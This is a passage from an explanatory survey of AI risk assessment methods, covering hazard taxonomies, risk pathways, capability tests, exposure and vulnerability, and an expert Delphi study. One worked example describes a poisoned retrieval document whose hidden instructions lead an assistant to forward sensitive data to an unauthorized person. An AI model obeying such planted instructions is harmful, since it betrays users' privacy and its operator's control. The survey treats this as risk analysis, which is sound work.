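### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues offer one of the more detailed methods for finding AI hazards and tracing their effects. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a complex system is to fail and how bad the consequences would be. The technique became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme. Nuclear engineers use it to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and how likely each one is.

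Engineers usually estimate how often a system such as a power grid will fail from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but this method doesn't fit AI systems. A neural network has no comparable parts, its behaviour may change with every new release, and there is little history of the worst failures. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore search for hazards by examining a system's characteristics, and they estimate probabilities in wide bands. Because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one, they put breadth before precision.

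Their taxonomy has five levels. At the top are four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the inputs, settings and surroundings that let a system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, where the harm occurs (individuals, society or the biosphere).

The levels below these are, in descending order, groups of aspects, single aspects, clusters of related hazards and individual hazards. For example, societal infrastructure and institutions is one aspect in the impact domains, and an AI-induced failure of the power grid is one hazard under it.

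This taxonomy covers more than hazards as disaster researchers define them. Its impact domains list who or what could be harmed, which is closer to exposure. Including them helps an assessor think of scenarios, but it means that the assessor cannot treat the whole taxonomy as a list of hazards.

An assessor works through the taxonomy one aspect or group of aspects at a time, holding everything else fixed and asking what harm would become possible if that aspect or group reached its highest plausible level. The hazards listed at the taxonomy's lowest level are only examples, so assessors have to add their own. They can borrow from catalogues in other fields, such as MITRE ATT&CK, which lists cyberattack techniques. Its phishing entry might suggest hazards such as AI-written messages tailored to deceive a particular person.

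The assessor then traces a path from each hazard to a harm. Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate its six elements with an AI assistant that consults a store of documents before it answers:

1. The *source aspect* is the assistant's ability to take in outside documents.
2. This creates a *hazard near the source*: an attacker could plant a document containing false data or hidden instructions.
3. In an *intermediate step*, the assistant processes the document and adds it to the store.
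4. The problem then *propagates*: the assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, and this prompts it to do something nobody intended.
5. This produces a *hazard near the harm*: the assistant forwards sensitive data to an unauthorized person.
6. The harm occurs in the *terminal aspect*, in this case people's privacy and security.

Assessors can follow such a path forwards from the system or backwards from a harm. Working backwards may reveal causes that the forward analysis missed. The path also involves more than one component. Wisakanto and colleagues describe the hazards near the end of a path as vulnerabilities through which risks become harms. In the example, the assistant could not have leaked the data if its operator had never given it access.

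### From a path to a risk level

For each scenario, the assessor estimates how severe the harm would be and how likely it is within a set period. Severity has six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with reference points for deaths, economic damage and environmental damage. Likelihood has nine levels, from less than 1 in a trillion to more than 1 in 10.

Nobody has good intuitions about the probability of a long chain of events, so the assessor estimates the steps separately. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version for misuse:

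$$P(\text{harmful scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". If the three probabilities were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the scenario would have a probability of 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the formula avoids multiplying averages from different groups. Finding evidence for each step is difficult. If testers bypass a safety filter in 30 per cent of attempts, for example, an assessor can use that rate as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembles real misuse.

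A spreadsheet converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. It produces a report card, a log of the reasoning, and a table that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. The report card gives the highest risk level for each group of aspects and overall. It also sorts the results under six broad dangers to society, such as critical infrastructure failure and governance breakdown.

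The conversion table is a risk matrix, so Cox's objections to matrices apply to it, though likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude help for the reasons Levine gives in favour of logarithmic scales. Reporting the maximum is also a problem, because a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same overall result as a system with forty, and only the table of counts shows the difference.

When assessors disagree, they first compare their reasoning and then use the highest remaining estimate, to guard against underestimating the risk. This is a reasonable precaution, but it raises the results, and tends to raise them more in larger teams. A company comparing two systems should therefore use teams of the same size, and preferably the same people.

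Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the results are hard to check. There is little data on rare or unprecedented events to compare estimates with, two teams may not reach the same figure, and the workbook's examples may limit what assessors imagine. They described the spreadsheet as an alpha version in initial user testing. For now, the log is probably more useful than the risk level, because someone who disagrees with the result can use it to find the first step they dispute.

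### Where Chin's pathways start

Chin borrows the idea of risk pathways from Wisakanto and colleagues but uses a simpler model, in which a hazard leads to an event, which leads to a consequence. He applies it to six catastrophic risks without assigning probabilities or severities.

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Model with relevant capabilities | Release of a dangerous agent | Mass injury and death |
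| Cyber offence | Model with offensive cyber capabilities | Cyberattack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or international relations |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | Humans lose autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-intensive data centres | Growing use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
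| Geopolitical | Destabilized international relations | Almost any trigger | War |

In the top four rows, the hazard is a capability or an AI that has it. Chin chooses capabilities because they are dual-use, meaning they can do good or harm. For example, a model that can break into computers can also help people defend them. Wisakanto and colleagues would treat that ability as the source aspect and reserve "hazard" for something it could lead to, such as a bypass of security controls. The two papers could therefore describe a cyberattack as the same series of steps but call different steps the hazard.

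If a capability is the hazard, reducing the hazard means making the model less capable, which also removes the benefits. Chin faces this problem with gradual loss of control. People mostly want AIs that are good at many tasks, so he expects much of the work of managing this risk will have to come later, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. If the hazard is instead the bypass of a security control, a developer can try to prevent the bypass and keep the capability.

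The environmental and geopolitical risks don't start from a capability. A data centre uses the same amount of electricity however capable its models are. In the geopolitical pathway, the hazard results from an earlier race between countries to develop AI, and Chin admits that it is hard to say what the hazard and the event are. He also acknowledges that separating hazards from other sources of risk is somewhat subjective. The table is useful for seeing where someone could intervene in each pathway, but its hazards are too different in kind to rank.

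### What a capability test measures

AI companies' safety frameworks generally include tests of what their models can do in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. Chin compares these tests to hazard analysis in safety engineering. The comparison is good because a capability test measures how strong a hazard is, but not the rest of the risk.

A hypothetical model breaks into an undefended practice network in 30 per cent of its attempts. Attackers use it ten times a year against each of two hospitals. One hospital's security staff stop 90 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, and the other's stop 20 per cent. The first hospital can expect 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3 break-ins a year and the second 10 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 2.4. The second faces eight times as many break-ins, although the model and its test score are the same. How many patients would suffer also depends on whether the hospital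 can work without its computers.

The lack of defenders in the practice attacks inflates the 30 per cent success rate as a forecast of real attacks, while other weaknesses of testing lower it. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that testers often cannot tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, and that a failed attempt does not prove the model lacks the ability. A more patient attacker with better tools might succeed more often than the testers did. The 30 per cent is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often attacks would succeed outside the test.

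A low score on a capability test can be stronger evidence about risk than a high one. If a scenario requires an ability that the model lacks, it can't happen, no matter who is exposed or how vulnerable they are. Wisakanto and colleagues allow assessors to assign a lower likelihood on these grounds. A high score doesn't show that the harm will occur, because that also requires someone to misuse the model and people it can reach. But relying on a low score requires testers to have found the limits of the model's ability, which is what they find hardest to establish.

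Chin's historical comparison for biological risk, the 2001 anthrax attack, shows that much of the risk can depend on factors outside the AI model. The attack killed five people in the United States and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to grow, store and dry the spores. An assessor could learn something about the knowledge a model might supply by testing its answers about biology, but the test would not show who has a laboratory.

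### Systems with too many uses to list

A skin cancer program performs one task, so an assessor can list most of its hazards. General-purpose AI has many uses, including some its makers did not foresee. A large language model, which produces text in response to written instructions, may be used in medicine, finance, programming and teaching. Zanotti and colleagues note that it could therefore give a wrong diagnosis, lose someone's money with a bad stock market prediction, or help a criminal write malware or disinformation. They call language models "multi-hazard systems", meaning that one system carries many hazards, whether or not those hazards affect one another.

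Such a system is hard to assess before deployment (*ex ante*) because nobody can list all its uses, and some abilities appear only after people start using a model or developers make it larger. An assessment after deployment (*ex post*) can draw on actual events. For the skin cancer program, the clinic could follow up its patients and count the missed melanomas. It would still have to estimate how many melanomas its doctors would have missed without the program.

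Even a thorough assessment of a deployed language model soon becomes incomplete, because it covers only the uses people have tried so far, and people keep trying new ones. An assessor who studied a year of medical errors would learn little about a type of fraud that someone invents the following month.

Zanotti and colleagues connect this problem with van de Poel's (2016) idea of an *experimental technology*. A technology is experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to readily assess its benefits and risks. Nanotechnology and drugs for human enhancement are other possible examples. A technology can still be experimental after it leaves the laboratory. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, reached a million users in five days, and Zanotti and colleagues count language models as experimental because nobody had used them on such a scale before.

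It would be more accurate to call particular models and uses experimental than to apply the label to language models as a whole. After almost four years of mass use, developers have a good deal of experience with chatbots that make up facts or help with homework. But much of that experience comes from models they have since replaced, and it may not apply to a new model that can do more, or that acts on a user's computer instead of only answering questions.

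### Severe uncertainty

In *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty*, a chapter in the conference volume *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025) consider what happens to risk assessment when probabilities are unavailable. With a fair die, a player knows every possible outcome and its probability. Analysts of real risks usually know less, but they can often quantify their uncertainty, for example as a probability of 1 to 5 per cent. Under *severe uncertainty*, analysts cannot assign meaningful probabilities or cannot list all the possible outcomes.

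Their chapter gives an example of a known outcome with an unknown probability. If a model can write code, an assessor can easily foresee that someone may get around its safeguards and use it to write malware. It is unclear how anyone could assign a probability to this before the model is widely used. Exposure is also uncertain, since the number of users and the range of uses keep changing. Vulnerability is uncertain too, because an assessor has to know the harmful uses and whom they affect before judging how susceptible those people are.

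Some of this uncertainty shrinks once a model is in use, because its developer can count the attempts to make it produce malware and estimate how many succeed. The two approaches conflict over events that have never happened, whose likelihood is harder to estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues would still have the assessor choose a likelihood band, because they argue that waiting for better evidence can lead authorities to neglect serious risks. They add that a precise estimate isn't necessary, since a possible global catastrophe may have large expected harms even if its probability is far below 1 per cent.

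A decision may depend on where in the estimated range the probability lies. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people, and assessors place its probability anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. The expected number of deaths is then between 10,000 and 1. An expensive safeguard might be well worth its cost at the high end of that range and hard to justify at the low end. Using the highest estimate favours the safeguard. That may be the right policy for irreversible harm, but it is a choice about how cautious to be, and people should be able to debate it as such.

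### Reducing a risk without naming the hazard

Zanotti and colleagues claim that splitting a risk into components remains useful even when its hazards are hard to predict. They accept that nobody can reduce a completely unspecified hazard, such as a misuse that no one has thought of, but argue that authorities can identify areas of concern and limit the use of language models in them. A regulator could restrict their use for medical diagnosis without knowing which diseases they will misdiagnose. Developers could constrain the answers their models give. Zanotti and colleagues also cite a proposal by Knott and others that companies should be allowed to release a generative model only if they provide a reliable tool for detecting its output.

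A company can also act on the other components of risk. It can reduce exposure by releasing a model to a small number of users first, and it can prioritize protecting especially vulnerable groups, such as children and older people with little experience of AI.

Reducing a risk doesn't always require estimating it. People can move out of a volcano's reach without knowing the probability of an eruption. Similarly, a hospital that keeps a language model away from its prescriptions reduces the risk of wrong doses, even if it doesn't know how often the model would have made a mistake.

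But these measures still depend on some idea of the hazard. A regulator that restricts diagnosis has already identified a broad hazard, medical error. Vulnerability also depends on the hazard, so deciding which group to protect first requires knowing something about it. A sloping roof protects a house from ash but not from a glowing avalanche. Older people may be more susceptible to a chatbot that pretends to be a relative, while professional programmers may be more susceptible to a model that suggests insecure code, because they are the ones who will use it.

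So the claim holds when people can roughly identify a hazard but cannot give it a probability. When they cannot identify it even roughly, exposure is the only component they can still reduce with any confidence, by letting fewer people use the system or giving it access to fewer things. Such limits can also remove benefits. A ban on diagnosis by language models prevents their errors, but it also prevents correct diagnoses that a doctor would have missed. To decide whether the ban is justified, a regulator needs at least a rough estimate of the harm from the errors and the benefit of those correct diagnoses.

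## Exposure, vulnerability and response in AI systems

An assessor who knows little about a hazard can still ask what it could reach. For a volcano, they can draw a line on a map and count the people and buildings inside it. An AI system has no such boundary, and its number of users can be a very poor guide to how many people it could harm.

### Counting what is within reach

Suppose 40 loan officers at a bank use a program that recommends which applicants should get a loan. The program helps decide 60,000 applications a year, and the applicants may not know it exists. Counting only the loan officers as exposed would leave out nearly everyone a wrong recommendation could hurt. Counting everyone connected to the bank would be no more useful, so the assessor has to name a harm first. For wrongful refusals, the exposed people are the applicants. If a refusal could make a family lose their home,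 the rest of the household is exposed too.

The bank is also exposed, because it depends on the program. A bank that uses it for a tenth of its loans has less at stake than one that uses it for all of them, so the share of work that depends on the program is a better measure than the number of banks. (Many banks may also depend on the same model.)

People can be exposed to risks from AI without using it or being subject to its decisions. Zanotti and colleagues point out that training and running AI models takes a lot of energy, and that the resulting greenhouse gases have a potentially global impact. Because practically everyone is exposed to these emissions, including people who have never used a computer, counting exposed people can't distinguish a wasteful system from an efficient one. An assessor has to compare the systems' emissions, which are part of the hazard.

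Rights are even harder to handle. Some accounts treat the applicants' right to equal treatment as itself exposed. This captures a wrong that a list of losses would miss, such as when the program marks a woman down for her sex but the bank lends her the money anyway. But each applicant has this right, so counting 60,000 people and 60,000 rights would count everyone twice. It is safer to count the people once and treat the violation of a right as one of the harms they may suffer.

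### Wide reach and high vulnerability

The main concern with social robots is how vulnerable their users are. These robots follow social rules and simulate emotions, and people use them in caring for older adults and teaching children, including autistic children. Zanotti and colleagues consider their hazard reasonably low because their mistakes are mostly "social errors" such as misreading someone's feelings. Exposure is often low too, since the robots typically work in small, controlled settings, unlike recommender systems, which do little harm to most individuals but reach enormous numbers of them.

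Some invented figures illustrate why both cases deserve attention. A recommender system that seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of its billion users each year harms 10,000 people, while a robot that seriously harms 1 in 50 of the 500 children it works with harms 10. A regulator who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should start with the recommender system, but a parent deciding whether to enrol a child in the robot programme should care more about the 1 in 50 risk, which is 2,000 times the risk to each recommender user.

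Either profile can change. A phone app could offer the same simulated affection as a robot to millions of lonely people, without a nurse or teacher present. Zanotti and colleagues note that recommender systems can also exploit their users' weaknesses to sell more. If a system learns what a compulsive shopper clicks on and shows her more of it, the most susceptible users become the most exposed, and multiplying average exposure by average vulnerability will understate the harm.

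### Limited release

The most direct way to reduce exposure is to restrict who may use a system. Age limits on social networks do this, at least in principle. Releasing a general-purpose model to a few users first, as Zanotti and colleagues suggest, also lets the developer collect data and fix problems before everyone else is exposed.

They also raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that some risks may emerge only when very many people use a system. One reason is that some harms are rare. If a chatbot drives 1 in 100,000 users into a serious crisis each year, a one-year trial with 1,000 users has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one case, while a trial with 300,000 has about a 95 per cent chance.

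Other harms depend on what share of a community uses the system. A teacher can keep setting essays if one student has a language model write hers, but if the whole class does this, the school may have to change how it teaches and tests. Which people a developer gives access to can therefore matter more than how many. A trial with every student in a single school might reveal effects that a trial with 300,000 students scattered across a continent could miss.

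Zanotti and colleagues reply that small trials are still helpful but can't replace monitoring after release. Problems are easy to notice and stop in a small, controlled trial, but it shows little about society at large, while a bigger trial is more realistic but puts more people at risk. They see no easy way around this. They favour continuous assessment and consider small steps and trial and error a promising approach. This answers the objection only if the developer can still reverse a step. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

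Limited release works differently when the danger comes from what users do to other people. Suppose a developer reserves a model's strongest hacking functions for 200 vetted security researchers. The hospitals that an attacker might target are as exposed as before, because they were never users. The restriction mostly reduces the hazard, by limiting the number of possible attackers and so making an attack less likely. It may also reduce vulnerability, if the researchers find flaws in hospital software and the hospitals fix them before criminals get similar tools.

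### Vulnerable people and vulnerable machines

Many writers on AI use "vulnerability" to mean a weakness in the AI system. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, define vulnerabilities as internal weaknesses of AI systems and hazards as sources of harm external to them. Hendrycks and Mazeika seem to use the word in a similar sense when they say that robustness research reduces vulnerability.

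*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) classifies the vulnerabilities of AI-controlled machines in critical infrastructure by origin. For example, glare or a hostile signal may mislead the camera of a drone inspecting a power station (an exogenous vulnerability), the drone's sensors may wear out (endogenous), or an attacker may exploit a worn sensor (mixed). The paper is mainly concerned less with machines breaking down than with designers failing to anticipate surprises.

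Both senses of vulnerability are legitimate because they concern harm to different things. If the harm is damage to the drone, its worn sensor is a vulnerability. If the harm is the drone hitting an engineer, the sensor is a driver of the hazard, and vulnerability concerns the engineer, including whether they are wearing a helmet. An assessor who switches between these senses can easily overlook the engineer's vulnerability. Xia and colleagues reviewed 16 AI risk assessment frameworks from governments, companies and other organizations and found that all 16 consider vulnerability. Under their definition, however, a framework could count as considering vulnerability without assessing how susceptible people are.

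### Labels and layers

Rules that protect vulnerable people tend to name specific groups, usually children and older adults. Zanotti and colleagues call these the prototypical vulnerable populations, but also ask whether AI requires new categories.

Bioethicists have argued about vulnerability for longer. Luna (2018), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, argues that taxonomies are not useful for analysing vulnerability and describes it as a set of layers. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* recounts one of her examples, in which a woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but becomes vulnerable in a country that restricts reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and illiterate. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes layers as dispositions that lead to harm only when a condition called a trigger activates them. They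 can come from inside the person, like an illness, or from outside, like a policy.

A 78-year-old widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might have three layers of vulnerability: he is grieving, he lives alone, and the app can charge his bank card without asking. A steep price rise once he has grown attached to the chatbot might trigger them. A spending limit would remove only the third layer. His loneliness may be what Luna calls a cascade vulnerability, one that brings on or worsens others, because the more he relies on the chatbot, the fewer people he may see. Luna proposes ranking layers as well as identifying them, and a cascade vulnerability is a good one to address first.

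*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which applies Luna's ideas to AI that imitates people, reports an argument by Carol Levine and colleagues (2004) that labelling groups as vulnerable restricts people who don't need protection and leaves out people who do. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 are over 70. If 10 per cent of the older users and 4 per cent of the younger ones are easy to manipulate, that makes 200 older people and 320 younger ones. A rule for the over-70s would then restrict 1,800 people needlessly and miss 320 of the 520 who need help.

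Labeling people as vulnerable can also harm them. *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* explains Luna's concern that people will come to see groups such as women as inherently vulnerable, when particular conditions make them so. Protecting a group may amount to excluding it. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, for example, examines the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients in low- and middle-income settings from genetic research.

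*Exploring layers of vulnerability during COVID-19* provides some field evidence for layers. Local informants in Indonesia, Nepal and Vietnam named the groups they considered vulnerable, and their answers helped recruit participants. The participants' stories fitted the idea of layers better than the idea of vulnerable groups. The informants' lists also mixed components, putting people with weak immune systems (vulnerability) together with healthcare workers (exposure). The study is qualitative, so it supports layers as a description of people's lives but does not show that a policy built on layers would protect more people.

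The best argument for labels is that they are easy to apply. An app can check a user's age once, but to find out who is grieving, isolated or in debt, it would have to collect information that someone could use to manipulate those users. One alternative is to remove a layer for everybody. If every account had a spending limit, for example, the company wouldn't need to know which users are lonely.

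### The vulnerability of whole societies

Luna's layers describe the vulnerability of people and groups, while Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, ask what makes humanity as a whole vulnerable. They think researchers on existential risk concentrate too much on spectacular hazards that could kill everyone directly, and overlook slower paths to extinction. In their terms, a hazard is what kills us, vulnerability is how we die, and exposure is the interface between the two.

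They sort vulnerabilities by how they come about, and three of their four types correspond to concepts from law.

| Type | Origin | Legal concept | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Human existence | None | People need food, water and air |
| Passive | A failure to act | Omission | No defence against asteroids |
| Active | Careless or badly designed action | Negligence | Security flaws in computer chips used everywhere |
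| Intentional | A deliberate choice | Intention | Intelligence services keep software flaws open for their own use |

Both passive and active vulnerabilities can be built, institutional or cultural. The flawed chips are a built vulnerability. A lack of effective global institutions is a passive institutional one, while public distrust of the authorities, which undermines disaster response, is an active cultural one. Liu and colleagues similarly sort exposure by whether it comes from existing at all, an indirect link, a direct link or intention. They also distinguish the exposure of human society from that of the natural environment it depends on. Overfishing, for example, can matter to human survival even if most people don't notice it at first.

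The typology helps identify who could act to reduce a vulnerability. A government can order its intelligence service to report software flaws to the manufacturer, for example, but no law can remove the human need for air. The typology is less useful for sorting vulnerabilities into sharp categories. Liu and colleagues admit that the line between active and passive institutional vulnerability is thin. They also list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, which is odd because it is a source of harm and few people would want to maintain it on purpose.

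Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. People disagree about whether advanced AI is one of these exceptions. Liu and colleagues accept that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be enough to end humanity, but argue that AI could also contribute to a catastrophe less directly. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda could weaken international cooperation until governments can no longer deal with other dangers. Vulnerability is most of what there is to study about this indirect path, but someone who thinks the direct path is by far the most likely has little reason to study it.

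### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT-led study that asked 272 experts from 37 countries about severity, vulnerability and responsibility. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then change their ratings. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

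The experts rated 24 kinds of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. To rate severity over the five years to 2030, they distributed 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

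They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organizations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no further safeguards against AI risks. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was then at least 10 per cent. These five had the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% confidence interval |
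|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The intervals overlap so much that the order within the table means little. The first and third rows also overlap in content, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either.

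In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The probability for competitive dynamics fell by about 10 percentage points, to 7 per cent. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities (12 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 per cent), environmental harm (12 per cent), inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), and power centralization (11 per cent). None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

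The experts also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as members of the public and employees subject to AI decisions, had median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly all risks. Developers typically got 3 to 4. Companies that supply computing power or data got 2 for most risks, although the experts thought them more vulnerable to a few, including environmental harm and attacks on AI systems.

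The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable of 14 sectors of the economy. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, agriculture and manufacturing, and the arts got lower ratings, generally 2 to 3. The experts agreed most at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81 per cent of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings for actors but only 14 per cent of the "moderately vulnerable" ones.

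For most risks, the experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers and of governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 to 5, but that of affected stakeholders at only 2 to 3. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls this a "responsibility gap" and says it leads to misaligned incentives.

A gap between who is vulnerable and who is responsible is not alarming in itself. Saeri and colleagues compare it to aviation, where passengers are more vulnerable to a crash than the aircraft's designers but are not expected to inspect the engines. They worry because aviation has mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make designers care about passengers, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing. A developer who slows down to make a model safer bears the burden, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The experts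 also gave competitive dynamics and governance failure a 14 to 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the two groups they hold most responsible could both fail for related reasons.

### When vulnerability includes exposure

Saeri and colleagues define vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity together. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. Sensitivity is how much the actor would be harmed "if the hazard materialized". Combining the two into one rating spared the experts a second question about every actor and sector for every risk in an already long survey, but it also makes the answers harder to use.

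A hotel chain might get a 2 either because it hardly uses AI or because it uses AI everywhere but would cope well if the AI failed. In the first case, its rating could rise quickly once it buys an AI booking system, while in the second it might not change. Saeri and colleagues link the low ratings to sectors with less AI, which suggests that some of those sectors may be safe only for now. To stay safe, they need to know how sensitive they are to AI failures before they adopt AI, and they can't learn this from the combined rating.

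The ratings for affected stakeholders are also hard to interpret. The experts rated these people among the most vulnerable, but by definition they need not use AI, and some would have little exposure on a strict reading of "interact with or are dependent on". The experts may have taken any of three reasonable approaches, which measure different things: giving sensitivity more weight, counting being the subject of an AI decision as interaction, or asking who would suffer most.

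The ratings also can't serve as the vulnerability term when risk is calculated by multiplying its components. An expert who rated a risk as highly severe had presumably already considered whom it would reach and how badly they would be affected, so multiplying that severity by a vulnerability rating would count exposure and sensitivity twice.

Used with care, sector ratings can still help identify which sectors to examine more closely. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares expert vulnerability scores with the share of US federal documents that mention each sector in connection with each risk. High scores and few mentions may indicate a gap in policy. But a count of documents doesn't measure how much protection they give, and a single strict law may already cover the sector.

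### How far to trust the probabilities

Losses above $100 billion are enough to count as a catastrophe, so a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years does not mean a 10 per cent chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test showed that some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Fraud that cost $20 billion a year would still reach $100 billion if an expert added up the losses over five years. The levels also leave a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is above "severe" and below "catastrophic". The thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent either. Saeri and colleagues suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

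The experts know about AI risks but have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Some of the 272 experts volunteered, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Nearly four fifths came from Europe or North America. Letting people rate only their own fields makes use of their knowledge, but someone who has spent years on one danger may overrate it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

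Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures, from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. They defined catastrophe much more strictly, as around 800 million deaths, so the comparison doesn't show who is too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but by that standard, estimates of 1 per cent and 10 per cent would also be consistent.

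More rounds of a Delphi study remove disagreement that comes from misunderstanding, but the panel can still converge on a wrong answer, and risks such as misalignment have no historical rate to check against. The probabilities are best read as a record of how worried these specialists were in late 2025. The ratings of who is vulnerable are somewhat better grounded because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, better evidence could in principle settle who is exposed to what. Disagreement about responsibility is largely about values.

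### Response and the risk that remains

Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate who should act, but not which measures would work. That second question is about response. For the bank's loan program, response would include staff who can decide applications by hand if the program fails and an office that hears appeals. Appeals are an obvious response to wrong decisions, but only 5 of the 16 frameworks that Xia and colleagues reviewed explicitly include people's right to contest an AI system's decisions.

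The capacity to respond is also limited. If the program wrongly refuses 2 per cent of its 60,000 applicants in a year, 1,200 people have grounds to appeal. An office that can hear 300 appeals a year will correct at most a quarter of these mistakes. If the error rate fell to 0.5 per cent, the same office could hear every case. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that a safeguard removes the same percentage of the harm whatever the error rate.

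Risk managers call the risk before safeguards *inherent* and the risk that remains after them *residual*. In the example, the inherent risk is 1,200 uncorrected refusals a year and the residual risk is at least 900. Zanotti and colleagues warn against confusing this distinction with the one between assessments before and after deployment. Before deployment, the bank has to estimate both figures. Afterwards, it can observe the residual risk but still has to estimate what would have happened without the appeals office.

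The Delphi study's "business as usual" scenario assumes that existing safeguards continue, so it describes residual risk under the practices of 2025 rather than inherent risk. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities is therefore the experts' estimate of what further measures would achieve. It excludes the effect of what developers and governments were already doing, and removing those measures could push the risk above 21.5 per cent.

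Safeguards can create risks too. Suppose the makers of the symptom checker, which harmed 50 people a year, make it send everyone with chest pain straight to hospital. That prevents 30 of the 50 cases. But the hospital fills up, and 10 other patients come to harm because they wait too long. The new total is

$$50 - 30 + 10 = 30$$

and an assessor who looked only at the program's own users would report 20. Xia and colleagues use the term "mitigation risk" for both the harm that a safeguard fails to prevent and the harm that it introduces. Only two of their 16 frameworks consider it, one from the government of New South Wales and one from a Dutch organization, and both do so only briefly. The first asks, "Are there any residual risks?" Someone could answer that question honestly without ever thinking of the crowded hospital.

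Help can also make the people it is meant for more vulnerable. *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* describes a taxonomy by Mackenzie and colleagues that distinguishes inherent vulnerability, which comes from having a human body, from situational vulnerability, which comes from circumstances. The taxonomy also includes *pathogenic* vulnerability, which can arise from assistance itself. The widower would be an example if his family gave him the chatbot to relieve his loneliness and then visited less often.

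Liu and colleagues describe similar effects on a larger scale. AI surveillance might help governments catch someone who is engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents. It might also reveal the location of nuclear weapons that a country had thought secure, making deterrence less stable. They are also wary of simple technical fixes, such as paying for more research on AI safety. The research may be indispensable, but politicians who lack the will for harder changes could fund it and consider the problem solved.

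## How risks interact and what that does to the total

A more cautious symptom checker can reduce the risk of missed illness but increase the risk of overcrowded hospitals. Climate researchers often find similar links between risks. A hot summer can shut down power stations, ruin harvests and feed wildfires, while experts on energy, farming and fire each assess the effects in their own field.

### What interacts, and how

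Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) searched three IPCC special reports and found at least a dozen terms for complex risks that had no official definition and were used loosely. To bring some order to this, *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* sets out three levels of complexity and three kinds of interaction.

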